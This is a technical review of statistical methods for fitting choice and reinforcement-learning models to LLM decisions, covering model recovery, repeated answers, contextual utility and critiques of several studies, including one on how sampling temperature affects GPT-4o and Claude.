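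Many studies of human learning fit a model with two learning rates, find a higher rate for good outcomes, and conclude that people learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, simulated learners with equal rates and a tendency to repeat earlier choices whatever the result. Fitting the usual model, which has no term for repetition, wrongly gave unequal rates. Conversely, fitting a model with a repetition term but only one learning rate wrongly gave a tendency to repeat when the simulated learners had unequal rates and no such tendency.

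A hybrid model with both features recovered the right parameters in each case. The usual model had found a difference between learning rates in data from 143 people, but the difference disappeared when Sugawara and Katahira fitted the hybrid. A simpler hybrid, in which only the latest choice affected the next one, left some of the difference in place, so the extra term needed roughly the right form. In two published datasets that had shown unequal rates, fitting the full hybrid confirmed the result in one but not the other. The same confusion could easily arise with LLMs, which rarely switched options in the two-option learning study described earlier.

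### Model recovery

Once there are several candidate models, researchers usually compare how well each one fits the real choices. Model recovery tests whether that comparison can be trusted. The researcher simulates many datasets from each model, fits every model to every dataset, and counts how often each one wins. The result is a confusion matrix, such as this invented one:

| Model that generated the data | Plain softmax wins | Softmax with position bias wins |
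|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 90% | 10% |
| Softmax with position bias | 40% | 60% |

With real data, the researcher knows only which model won. If the two models were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that plain softmax generated the data, given that it won, is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4), or 0.69. A win for position bias is stronger evidence, because the corresponding probability is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 0.86. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* calls the table of these reversed probabilities an inversion matrix.

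*Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* tested recovery for 12 models of how people revise their beliefs, using parameter values estimated from its participants. Recovery was strong for nearly all of the models, including the two that had performed best on the real data.

Sometimes researchers can't tell from the data which of two models is right. *Validation and Comparison of Non-Stationary Cognitive Models* (2024) cross-fitted two models of how a person's parameters change during a session. The errors in the estimated parameters were about the same whichever model had generated the data, so a researcher who only wants the estimates can use either model.

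Model recovery tests only the models the researcher thought of. If an LLM follows some other process, model comparison will still rank one of the candidates first.

### Three answers to one problem

Helzner's 100 problems were each shown in three orders but fitted as 300 independent choices. In another rival process, the LLM decides once per problem, with the softmax probabilities, and then picks the same claim in all three orders. This doesn't bias the estimate of α, because the LLM still takes the better option at the rate the softmax gives, but the 300 choices contain only as much information as 100 independent choices.

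More generally, let ρ be the correlation between two answers to the same problem. With three answers per problem, the true variance of the estimate is larger than the model reports by a factor of

$$1 + 2\rho.$$

If the answers always agree, ρ is 1 and the standard error is too small by a factor of √3. For example, with an α of 5 and two options 0.2 apart, the model reports a standard error of 0.65 when the real one is 1.13. A nominal 90% interval extends 1.645 reported standard errors either side of the estimate. That is only 1.645/√3, or 0.95, real ones, and a normal variable falls within 0.95 standard deviations of its mean 66% of the time. Weaker correlations do less damage:

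| Correlation between answers (ρ) | Standard error too small by a factor of | Coverage of a nominal 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 1.22 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 76% |
| 0.75 | 1.58 | 70% |
| 1 | 1.73 | 66% |

These figures come from a large-sample approximation that omits the prior. The standard checks would not reveal any of this, because they simulate choosers that answer each presentation independently.

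The repeated presentations also make the problem easy to detect. In the example, an LLM that answered independently each time would take the better option 73% of the time, and its three answers would all agree in about 41 of the 100 problems, give or take 5. If the LLM decided once per problem, they would agree in all 100. The observed agreement has to be compared with what the fitted model predicts, because high agreement is normal when choices are easy. If the LLM takes the better option 98% of the time, even independent answers will all agree in about 95% of problems.

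If the answers always agree, the researcher can count each problem once. If they agree more often than expected but not always, the model needs a term for each problem, shared by its three answers, like the grouping term that restored coverage in the benchmark study by Bowyer and colleagues.

### Decoding, order and wording

Near-deterministic decoding is the most direct cause of repeated answers. At a sampling temperature of 0, which Helzner included for both LLMs, repeating a question should add almost no information. Reordering the options changes the prompt, but the answer will change only if the LLM is sensitive to order. Higher temperatures may not help much when one answer has nearly all the probability, as may be the case for the near-deterministic reasoning LLMs in the 2026 study by Ge and colleagues.

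Order effects instead make the answers to one problem disagree more often, so the reported standard error can be too large. In the position-bias example, it is 1.3 when the real one is 1.1. But every problem shares the same bias, so adding problems just narrows the posterior around the wrong value.

Most studies also use the same prompt wording for every choice. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how much the wording matters in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*. They gave seven LLMs lotteries with numerical probabilities and fitted prospect theory to their choices. They then replaced the numbers with phrases such as "highly likely", using each LLM's own choices to estimate the probability it attached to each phrase. The estimated parameters changed, but some of the change may be because the phrases only approximated the original probabilities.

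An interval from one wording does not account for this variation. Suppose log α varies between equally reasonable wordings with the same standard deviation as the posterior. A 90% interval from one wording would then contain the average log α across wordings only 76% of the time. More choices with the same wording would lower the coverage, because the interval would shrink while the variation between wordings stayed the same. The researcher needs several wordings and a model that lets α differ between them.

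### Tidy estimates from a wrong model

Plausible parameter estimates are poor evidence that a choice model fits. For Qwen2.5-14B, Wang, Lin and colleagues estimated a payoff curvature of 0.50, a loss aversion of 1.91 and a probability distortion of 0.90. These values would seem only slightly unusual for a person, since the human benchmarks were 0.67, 2.63 and 0.69. But the fitted model's predicted choice rates were wrong by 26 percentage points on average, and it failed both of the study's criteria for an acceptable fit. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average error was only 5 points and the model passed, but the estimated loss aversion was 0.01, which would mean that losses hardly affected the LLM's choices.

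The choice rule also makes these numbers harder to interpret, because it fixes sensitivity at 1. The curvature parameter therefore has to account for both the LLM's attitude to risk and how consistently it chooses.

A wrong model can also fit perfectly. For example, an LLM may be ambiguity averse, meaning that it dislikes options whose probabilities are unknown. Suppose an urn holds 100 red and black balls, and the LLM knows only that between 20 and 80 are red. A bet on red gives the best outcome if the ball drawn is red and the worst if it is black. An LLM that judges every option by its worst case, a rule called maxmin expected utility, values this bet at 0.2. If its α is 20, it will choose a gamble with a known 40% chance of the best outcome over this bet 98% of the time. An expected-utility model with the same α and a belief that only 20 balls are red reproduces this exactly. As Helzner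 points out, the ambiguity aversion then shows up in the model's estimate of the LLM's beliefs.

This stops working if the LLM is also offered bets on black and the model requires coherent beliefs. The worst-case value of a bet on black is also 0.2, but if 20 balls are red, 80 must be black. The best fit is 50 of each, which makes either bet better than the known gamble by 0.1. Nearly all of these choices therefore count as mistakes under the model. Suppose such bets make up a quarter of the problems, split equally between red and black, and the rest offer two known gambles whose values differ by 0.1, which the LLM gets right 88% of the time. Overall, the LLM takes the option with the higher value under the model 67% of the time, and the estimate of α falls from 20 to 6.9.

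In Helzner's urn task, even inconsistent beliefs might not lower α, because β can give each gamble its own probabilities. Helzner concludes that testing for ambiguity aversion requires a model with a parameter for it.

A low α can also come from an LLM that consistently follows a different rule. Suppose an LLM always takes the gamble with the smaller chance of the worst outcome. If that gamble also has the higher expected utility in 80% of problems, and the known gap in expected utility is always 0.1, the fitted α is 13.9. If it has the higher expected utility in 60% of problems, the fitted α is 4.1. The LLM is equally consistent in both cases, and α measures only how often its rule agrees with expected utility.

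Presenting each problem three times also helps distinguish a careless LLM from the rule-follower. A careless LLM that took the better option 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, would give three matching answers in only 52% of problems, while the rule-follower would do so in all of them.

### Comparing α across contexts

Even if the softmax rule is right, a value of α estimated on one set of choice problems may mean something different on another. Wilcox (2011), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, raised this issue for economists who estimate risk aversion with a fixed α. In such models, a more risk-averse person isn't always more likely to choose the safer option.

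Apesteguia and Ballester (2018), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, showed that the problem is widespread. One of their examples offers a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of $1 and a 10% chance of $60. The utility of an amount z is z^(1−ω)/(1−ω), where ω is risk aversion (at ω = 1 it is the logarithm of z). The middle column of the table gives the probability of taking the gamble when α is 1. The last column uses Wilcox's remedy, "contextual utility", which divides the difference in expected utility by the difference between the utilities of the best and worst possible outcomes. It sets α at 5:

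| Risk aversion (ω) | Standard softmax | Contextual utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.01 |

Under the standard rule, people with a risk aversion (ω) above about 0.75 become more likely to gamble as their risk aversion rises. The utility formula shrinks all differences in utility when ω is high, so a fixed α makes very risk-averse people look almost indifferent. A gambling rate of 33% fits a risk aversion of either 0.32 or 2.

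The effect on estimates can be substantial. In a 2015 version of their paper, Apesteguia and Ballester estimated the risk aversion of 253 people as 0.66 with the standard rule and 0.75 with a random parameter model, in which the randomness affects risk aversion instead of the utilities. For the most risk-averse people, the estimates were 1.46 with the standard rule and 1.87 with the random parameter model. Apesteguia and Ballester prefer the random parameter model to contextual utility, which can fail when a pair of gambles has more than three possible outcomes.

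Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, think some of this criticism goes too far. An extremely risk-averse person cares almost only about the worst outcome, so extra risk among the good outcomes barely matters to them, and a model should predict a weak preference. They also found that estimating the noise separately for each person made the standard model's estimates mostly agree with those of other models.

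*Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) proves that separate noise doesn't entirely solve the problem for the two most common utility formulas. In its example, Anne has a risk aversion of 0.8 and Bob 0.3, and Anne's choices are less noisy. Offered $8 for certain or an even chance of $4 or $12, Anne takes the safe option 60% of the time and Bob 57%. If all the amounts triple, the model predicts 62% for Anne and 65% for Bob, so the less risk-averse person now takes the safe option more often. This happens because tripling the amounts multiplies Bob's utility differences by 2.16 but Anne's by only 1.25.

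Helzner responds by comparing values of α only within one design, since his 0-to-1 utility scale matches Wilcox's rescaling as long as every problem has the same possible outcomes. The restriction is necessary because α depends on the range of payouts. Suppose payouts run from $0 to $3, utility is proportional to money, and α is 6. Two gambles worth $1 and $2 on average are a third of the scale apart, so the log-odds are 2. If another design adds a $30 prize, the same gambles are only a thirtieth of the scale apart, and the same behaviour requires an α of 60.

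This reply deals with the scale of utility, but comparisons within a design can still mislead if two LLMs have different gaps in expected utility for the same claims and the choices can't determine those gaps. Predicted choice probabilities on the same problems are safer to compare, because the choices give direct evidence about them.

### What posterior predictive checks add

Posterior predictive checks can expose a mismatch that the other checks miss, but only if they use the right summary of the choices. In the position-bias example, the fitted model exactly matches the overall rate at which the LLM takes the better option, 74%. Splitting the choices by order reveals the error, because the LLM takes the better option 98% of the time when that option comes first and 50% when it comes second.

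Helzner's LLM fits passed checks on three summaries, but none of these measures position effects or agreement between repeated answers. For models that combine ordinary and lottery choices, he suggests checking each kind separately to test whether a single α can describe both.

No summary can detect a wrong model that predicts the same choice probabilities as the right one. In the urn example, a researcher who only has bets on red can't separate pessimism from ambiguity aversion. The researcher also has to collect choices that the two explanations predict differently, such as bets on black, and use a model that requires coherent beliefs. Predicting choices in new problems is therefore a harder test than reproducing the choices used to fit the model.

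### Inference that allows for a wrong model

Some methods try to protect the estimates instead of only testing the model. *An Introduction to the Calibration of Computer Models* (2023) notes that robust methods often work well only when the mismatch is slight, such as occasional outliers. The equivalent in a choice model is adding a lapse rate, the probability that the LLM ignores the values and picks at random. Lapses matter most for very sensitive LLMs. If α is 50, the known gap is 0.2 and the LLM lapses on 4% of problems, a model without a lapse rate would estimate α at about 19.

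For larger mismatches, the same introduction describes adding a flexible "discrepancy" term and estimating it together with the parameters. For example, a choice model could include a term for an option's position. But if each claim had its own unrestricted term, those terms and β would explain the same choices, and α would be no easier to estimate.

*Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* proposes training a neural network on simulated data, then correcting the resulting posterior with a small set of real observations whose true parameters are known. The researcher doesn't need to know what is wrong with the model. Careful experiments can supply such observations in the physical sciences, but nobody has them for an LLM's α. However, a researcher can measure an LLM's choice probability on a particular problem by asking it many times in separate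 sessions, so this kind of correction would be more feasible for predicted choices than for α.

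## Recovery, calibration and interpretation in studies of LLM choices

Helzner ran most of the checks described so far before drawing any conclusion about an LLM, so his temperature study is a good test of what conclusions those checks can support. Other studies interpret similar parameters after fewer checks, and the published numbers in two of them suggest problems that simulation could have exposed.

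### The temperature study

If a higher sampling temperature makes an LLM's choices follow expected utility less closely, α should fall as the temperature rises. Helzner tested this on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two 2024 models since replaced by newer ones. Both models did the insurance task and the urn task, which is based on Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 paper on bets with unknown odds. The urn task's 30 gambles range from unambiguous to highly ambiguous.

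GPT-4o was run at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5. Claude was run at 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, the highest temperature Anthropic's interface allows. Each LLM made 300 choices per task at each temperature, and Helzner fitted the choice model separately to each of the 20 sets of choices.

### Resetting the prior

The default prior for α, with a median of 1, was poorly suited to these tasks. Under the model's other priors, the best and worst claims in a menu typically differ by about 0.19 in expected utility. A chooser with an α of 1 would choose the best claim over the worst only 55% of the time.

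Helzner therefore used prior predictive checks to choose a new one:

1. List 12 candidate lognormal priors for α.
2. For each candidate, draw 200 values of α, with β and δ from their own priors.
3. Use each draw to simulate the 300 choices in the real design.
4. Calculate how often the simulated choosers pick the option with the highest expected utility.
5. Select a candidate that gives a plausible rate for an LLM.

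Menus had two to four options, so random choice would pick the best one about 36% of the time. Under the selected priors, the rate is 78% for claims (median α of 20) and 76% for urns (median α of 33). The urn prior needs a higher median because the typical gap between gambles is only about 0.11. Multiplying the median α by the typical gap gives 3.8 for claims and 3.6 for urns, so the two priors describe similar behaviour. Because the gaps differ, the same α, such as 60, implies different behaviour on claims and urns.

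This procedure uses the features of the options but not the LLM's choices. The target rate may still depend partly on earlier data, because *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* justifies the new prior partly by the "strong EU-alignment" seen in LLM choices. It also says that very large values of α drawn from the default prior caused numerical overflow. Helzner's later paper rejects that explanation, and a simple calculation supports the correction. The value of α exceeds 100 in about two of every million draws from the default prior, compared with 1.6% of draws from the new insurance prior.

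### Checks on 300 choices

The recovery runs used the real designs and the new priors, with 20 replicates for each combination of LLM and task. *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* set the standards for α: an average error within 10% of the mean true value, an RMSE comfortably below 25% of it, and coverage of 85% to 95% for 90% intervals. Helzner reports that all four combinations met the first two standards and had nominal coverage.

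Twenty replicates are too few to establish much more than that. If the RMSE were 20% of the mean, the average error would have a standard error of about 4.5% of the mean. The replicates also include few choosers like the LLMs in the study. GPT-4o's estimate on urns at temperature 0 was 110, and only about one in 18 draws from the urn prior exceeds that value.

As reported earlier, the standard deviation of log α fell from 0.75 to between 0.21 and 0.29, and stricter sampler settings removed all 34 divergent transitions. The stricter settings barely changed the temperature trends. For example, the slope of α on temperature for GPT-4o on claims moved from −24.6 to −24.8.

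Helzner also ran posterior predictive checks on three summaries of each fit: the log-likelihood, how often the LLM chose the option with the highest predicted probability, and the average predicted probability of the chosen option. The p-value for each summary is the share of simulated datasets in which that summary is at least as high as in the real data, so a p-value near 0 or 1 would indicate a misfit. All 60 p-values fell between 0.32 and 0.66.

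That result is weaker evidence than it looks. If these p-values were uniform, as ordinary p-values are under a correct model, about 40 of the 60 would fall outside that range. They cluster near 0.5 because each simulation comes from a posterior fitted to the same choices, and β is flexible enough to match those choices closely. The checks rule out a gross misfit on these three summaries.

Each of these checks deals with α at one temperature, but the study's main claim is about how α changes between temperatures. The test that Wilson and Collins recommend for comparing conditions would address this claim directly. Here it would mean simulating data at all five temperatures with a known slope for α, fitting the model to the data from each temperature, and repeating this perhaps 100 times. The resulting 500 fits per combination of LLM and task would still take less computation than one SBC run.

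### How α changed with temperature

Helzner summarises the trend with a least-squares slope. For each posterior draw,

$$b = \frac{\sum_{\ell} (T_\ell - \bar{T})(\alpha_\ell - \bar{\alpha})}{\sum_{\ell} (T_\ell - \bar{T})^2},$$

where α_ℓ is the draw of α at temperature T_ℓ, and the bars denote averages over the five temperatures. Repeating this for every draw gives a posterior for the slope. For GPT-4o on urns, the posterior medians of α were 110.4, 106.9, 99.5, 84.0 and 52.2. Putting these medians into the formula gives −53.1/1.38, or −38.5, almost the same as the slope's posterior median:

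| LLM and task | Slope of α | 90% interval | Probability that the slope is negative | Probability that α falls at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, claims | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| Claude, claims | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 | below 0.01 |
| Claude, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |

For GPT-4o, both intervals exclude zero. If two gambles differ by 0.02 in expected utility, the urn medians imply that GPT-4o picks the better one 90% of the time at temperature 0 and 74% of the time at 1.5. The evidence for a fall at every step is much weaker, because the posteriors for neighbouring temperatures overlap. If all five posteriors were identical, the probability of a fall at every step would be only 1 in 120. GPT-4o's values of 0.09 and 0.12 are well above that baseline, while Claude's are close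 to it.

The urn result for GPT-4o depends heavily on the highest temperature, which wasn't available for Claude. Without that condition, the slope estimated from the reported medians and intervals is about −25, with a probability of about 0.78 that it is negative, compared with 0.77 for Claude. Between temperatures of 0 and 1.0, α falls by about 23% per unit of temperature for GPT-4o and about 19% for Claude, so the urn data provide little evidence that the two LLMs respond differently in this range.

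Helzner compared the LLMs directly on claims and found a probability of 0.82 that GPT-4o's slope is more negative than Claude's. Dropping GPT-4o's highest temperature did not change this probability. The result is suggestive, but there is still nearly a one in five chance that the order is reversed.

Repeated answers are a further weakness, especially at temperature 0. If GPT-4o's three answers to each urn problem always agreed at that temperature, the standard error of α there would be about 1.7 times the reported one, as in the earlier example. The probability of a negative slope would then drop from 0.98 to about 0.92, and the slope's 90% interval would include zero.

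### The smallest slope the study could detect

Claude's interval on claims runs from −42.9 to 30.8. It includes a fall as steep as GPT-4o's and an equally steep rise, so the data can't show that temperature has no effect on Claude.

Helzner makes this precise by calculating a minimum detectable slope. The posterior for Claude's slope has a standard deviation of 22.1. If it kept that width and a normal shape but had a different centre, it would put 95% of its probability below zero when centred on

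$$-1.645 \times 22.1 \approx -36.$$

Using the actual shape of the posterior instead of a normal curve gives 34.7, and letting the spread grow with α gives 36.0. A slope of −36 would lower α from about 86 at temperature 0 to 50 at temperature 1. GPT-4o's slope on the same task is −24.6, about two thirds as steep.

Even a slope of −36 is too small to detect reliably. The calculation centres the posterior on the true slope, but in practice the centre would vary from study to study by about as much as the posterior's width. With a true slope of −36, only about half of such studies would reach a probability of 0.95. The true slope would have to be about −55 for 80% of them to reach it. A study of Claude would have only about a 30% chance of detecting a slope the size of GPT-4o's.

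The posterior for the slope would have to be less than half its current width to give an 80% chance of detecting that slope. That would normally take about five times as many choices, or 1,500 at each temperature. Even that might not be enough in this design, because more choices among the same 30 claims can't remove the uncertainty about β. Adding new claims would be a better use of the extra choices.

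Helzner describes both of Claude's results as inconclusive. He calculated the minimum detectable slope only for claims and didn't transfer it to the urns, where the number of outcomes, the prior and the posterior widths all differ.

### Other priors and an arithmetic error

The new priors rest on a judgement about how often an LLM should pick the best option, so Helzner refitted all 20 sets of choices under three alternative priors. The first lowered the prior median of α by a factor of about 1.6, to 12 for claims and 20 for urns. The second raised it by about the same factor, to 33 for claims and 55 for urns. The third kept the median but increased the standard deviation of log α from 0.75 to 1.25.

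| LLM and task | Range of slopes over the four priors | Range of probabilities that the slope is negative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, claims | −30.7 to −22.6 | 0.987 to 0.991 |
| GPT-4o, urns | −44.8 to −36.8 | 0.984 to 0.994 |
| Claude, claims | −4.2 to −2.7 | 0.55 to 0.58 |
| Claude, urns | −17.0 to −14.0 | 0.75 to 0.77 |

The wider prior changed the slopes most. This makes sense because the estimates lie above the prior median, and a wider prior pulls them down less. The direction of the results doesn't depend on the prior for α.

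Earlier drafts gave slopes of −31, −3.6 and −18.8 for three of the four combinations, all too steep by a factor of exactly 1.25. The code had divided the covariance of temperature and α by n − 1 but the variance of temperature by n, which multiplies the slope by 5/4 when there are five temperatures. Recovery and SBC on α couldn't have caught this, because the mistake came after the fitting. Testing the code on five made-up values of α on a line with a slope of −20 would have exposed it, since the code would have returned −25. Multiplying a slope by 1.25 doesn't change its sign, so the probabilities in the drafts were correct.

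### Claims the checks support

According to Helzner, the checks can support the conclusions that the model fits adequately and that α differs between conditions with the same design. They can't support using a particular value of α to certify how rational an LLM is. On this reading, the study's best-supported result is that GPT-4o's fitted α is lower at a temperature of 1.5 than at 0 for the claims and gambles tested.

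The result applies to the whole procedure, not just the final choice, because the LLM's assessments, and so the model's features, also changed with temperature. If assessments made at higher temperatures reflect the options less faithfully, the features will predict the choices less well, and α may fall even though the LLM chooses as sharply as before. Changes in the gaps between options could have the same effect. Helzner suggests holding the features constant across temperatures, which would help separate these explanations. Repeating the study on urns doesn't separate them, because the urn task uses the same assessments and embeddings.

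The checks also don't show that temperature affects GPT-4o more than Claude, or that either LLM is averse to ambiguity. The model has no parameter for ambiguity aversion, and the fits pool gambles with known and unknown odds. Every temperature used the same 30 claims or gambles, so the trend might differ with another set. Helzner plans a hierarchical model that estimates one trend in log α from all five temperatures, but that model would need several sets of claims or gambles to address the reliance on a single set.

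### What other studies report

Three studies from 2025 fit learning or choice models to a wider range of LLMs. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* compares five LLMs with people on three psychological tasks. *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies bandit tasks, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. The third is the prospect-theory study by Wang, Lin and colleagues. The table compares all three with the temperature study. A check marked "None found" may still have been run.

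| Task | Parameters interpreted | Fitting method | Checks on the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims and urns | Sensitivity (α) | Bayesian, one fit per condition | Recovery and coverage from 20 replicates per combination; SBC; R-hat and divergences; other priors |
| Card gambling, betting and card sorting | Learning rate, loss aversion, risk aversion and eight others | Hierarchical Bayesian | R-hat; no recovery, coverage or SBC found |
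| Bandits | Inverse temperature, uncertainty bonus, repetition bonus | Hierarchical Bayesian | Recovery at human parameter values; fits to known algorithms; no repeated coverage study or SBC found |
| Lotteries | Payoff curvature, loss aversion, probability weighting | Maximum likelihood | Bootstrap intervals; two measures of fit |

SBC doesn't apply to the lottery study, because maximum likelihood produces no posterior. The mentalization study described earlier reports recovery for the models of one game but not for the hierarchical models of another.

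### Estimates at the edge of the allowed range

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* reports R-hat values below 1.01 for every parameter, so the chains produced similar distributions. But several estimates are at the edge of the range the models allow.

In the betting task, a player sees ten boxes, some red and some blue, one of which hides a coin. The player picks a colour and bets between 5% and 95% of the current points. The model gives the probability of picking red as

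$$P(\text{red}) = \frac{c\, r^{k}}{c\, r^{k} + (1 - c)(1 - r)^{k}},$$

where r is the share of red boxes, c is a bias towards red, and k is called probability distortion. The model limits k to 5. The mean estimate was 4.98 for GPT-4o and 4.99 for o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and the other three LLMs had medians between 4.8 and 4.95. The human mean was 2.9.

The study concludes that LLMs overestimate the probability of likely events. However, an LLM that judged the odds perfectly and always picked the likelier colour would also get an estimated k at the upper limit of 5. Picking the majority colour is the best strategy, and the LLMs did so almost every time. With six red boxes, four blue boxes and no colour bias, the choice model gives red a probability of only 0.88 at k = 5. Matching a player who picks red 99% of the time would take a k of about 11.

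The risk-aversion parameter has an identifiability problem. If a player with S points loses a bet of share b, the model values the outcome at

$$\log(1 + \rho S (1 - b)),$$

where ρ is risk aversion. When ρ is large, this is almost exactly log ρ + log(S(1 − b)). The first term is the same for every bet, so it cancels in the softmax and ρ stops affecting the choice.

The human median for ρ was 6.4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's was 692, a difference the study reports as significantly greater risk aversion. For a player who has 100 points, believes the chance of winning is 0.88, and has a choice consistency of 7 (close to Gemini's), raising ρ from 6.4 to 692 changes the probability of each bet by less than half a percentage point. Gemini's low bets are direct evidence of caution, but the size of ρ adds almost nothing to that evidence. A recovery experiment with true values of 10, 100 and 700 would have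 revealed the problem, because the simulated choices would have been nearly indistinguishable.

The comparisons between groups have another weakness. In the card-sorting task, mean estimated reward sensitivity was 0.9974 for people and 0.9997 for GPT-4o, on a scale from 0 to 1. The study reports this difference of 0.0023 as nearly 19 standard deviations. A hierarchical model pulls each participant's estimate towards the group mean, so the estimates may vary much less than the participants do. A test that treats 120 such estimates as independent measurements will exaggerate the evidence for a difference between groups.

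None of this affects the comparisons of scores, which come straight from the tasks. In the card-gambling task, for instance, all five LLMs clearly did better than people.

### Recovery at human values

The model used by Zhang and colleagues tracks an estimated reward Q and an uncertainty S for each option. The probability of choosing option k is proportional to

$$\exp\{b\,[Q_k + \varphi S_k + \text{repetition bonus}]\},$$

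where b is the inverse temperature and the repetition bonus applies only to the option chosen last. The uncertainty bonus, φ, measures "directed exploration", a preference for options that the player knows little about. In the harder of two tasks, the rewards of four options drifted over 300 rounds. The estimate of φ was 0.88 for people but between −2.5 and −10.5 for all 11 LLM set-ups, and the study concludes that the LLMs failed to explore effectively.

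Zhang and colleagues ran a recovery experiment in which they simulated participants from group-level values matched to their human estimates. All six group-level values fell inside their 90% intervals. But the simulated values of φ had a mean of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.85, and the LLM estimates lie between 4 and 13 standard deviations below that mean. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about recovery in the range of the LLM estimates.

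One interval in the recovery results also looks impossibly narrow. With 100 participants and a standard deviation of 0.85, the standard error of the mean would be 0.085 even if every participant's φ were known exactly. A 90% interval for the group mean should therefore be at least 0.28 wide, but the reported interval, from 0.831 to 0.914, is only 0.08 wide. Unless the study's sample size of 100 counts something other than participants, either the table contains an error or the posterior is far too narrow. SBC or a coverage study could distinguish between these explanations, but a single simulated dataset can't.

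Scale also partly explains the large negative values of φ. Choices depend on b × φ, so for the same response to uncertainty, a smaller b gives a φ that is larger in magnitude. φ is −10.5 for GPT-4o-mini with a prompt to think aloud and −2.5 for DeepSeek-R1, a ratio of about four. The values of b × φ are much closer, at −0.46 and −0.33. The sign of φ doesn't depend on scale, and it is negative for every LLM.

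A more informative check fitted the model to algorithms with known rules. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty, so φ should be positive. It was 1.4 in a simpler task with two options and stable rewards. In the drifting task it was −10.0, although the algorithm still used its bonus. A likely reason is that the model and UCB define uncertainty differently. The model's uncertainty about an untried option grows as rewards drift, but UCB's bonus for that option hardly grows. Zhang and colleagues interpret the negative value as a sign that UCB fails to explore effectively in this task. They may be right, but the result also means that a negative φ can come from an algorithm designed to favour uncertain options.

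In the two-option task, they also fitted the model to choices made by ε-greedy, an algorithm that ignores uncertainty. It takes the option with the best average so far, except in a share ε of rounds, when it picks at random. As ε rose from 0 to 0.9, the estimate of b fell steadily from 0.70 to 0.01, which supports reading b as a measure of randomness. The estimate of φ went from 3.3 to −4.5 and then up to 27, so φ is a poor measure of directed exploration when the player doesn't follow the model.

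Regret, the reward lost by not always taking the best option, doesn't depend on the choice model. In the drifting task, Gemini 2.0 Flash with a prompt to think aloud lost 1,504 points and people lost 1,509, although φ was −2.8 for Gemini and 0.88 for people. A negative φ is therefore compatible with human-level performance.

### Bootstrap intervals

Wang, Lin and colleagues estimated three prospect-theory parameters by maximum likelihood. Like Ge and colleagues, they got confidence intervals by bootstrapping, refitting the model to choices simulated from it.

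This amounts to a recovery experiment whose true values come from real estimates. Comparing the refitted estimates with the values that generated them would also measure bias without extra work. But the intervals can't account for the misfit that the study found in two of its seven LLMs.

Bootstrap results are also hard to interpret when an estimate lies on a boundary. Estimated loss aversion was 0.010 for both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the study treats these boundary values as signs of irregular choices. GPT-5 Mini's estimate was 4.000, which may be the upper limit. Simulating from a boundary value keeps the true value at the boundary in every simulated dataset, so the bootstrap can't show how the fit would behave if the LLM's loss aversion lay beyond it. The decisiveness estimates of 1000 in the study by Ge and colleagues have the same problem.

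The two measures of fit partly make up for this, because they use the real choices. One is the average error in predicted choice rates, which had to be at most 20 percentage points. The other is McFadden's pseudo-R², the proportional improvement in log-likelihood over random guessing, which had to be at least 0.10. A correct model can fail the second test, however. If an LLM chose each option half the time, a model that predicted this would have a pseudo-R² of zero. Qwen2.5-7B comes close to this case, with an average error of only 5 points but a pseudo-R² of 0.116. A low pseudo-R² may therefore mean that the LLM chooses almost at random, so the average error is the better guide to whether the model describes its choices.
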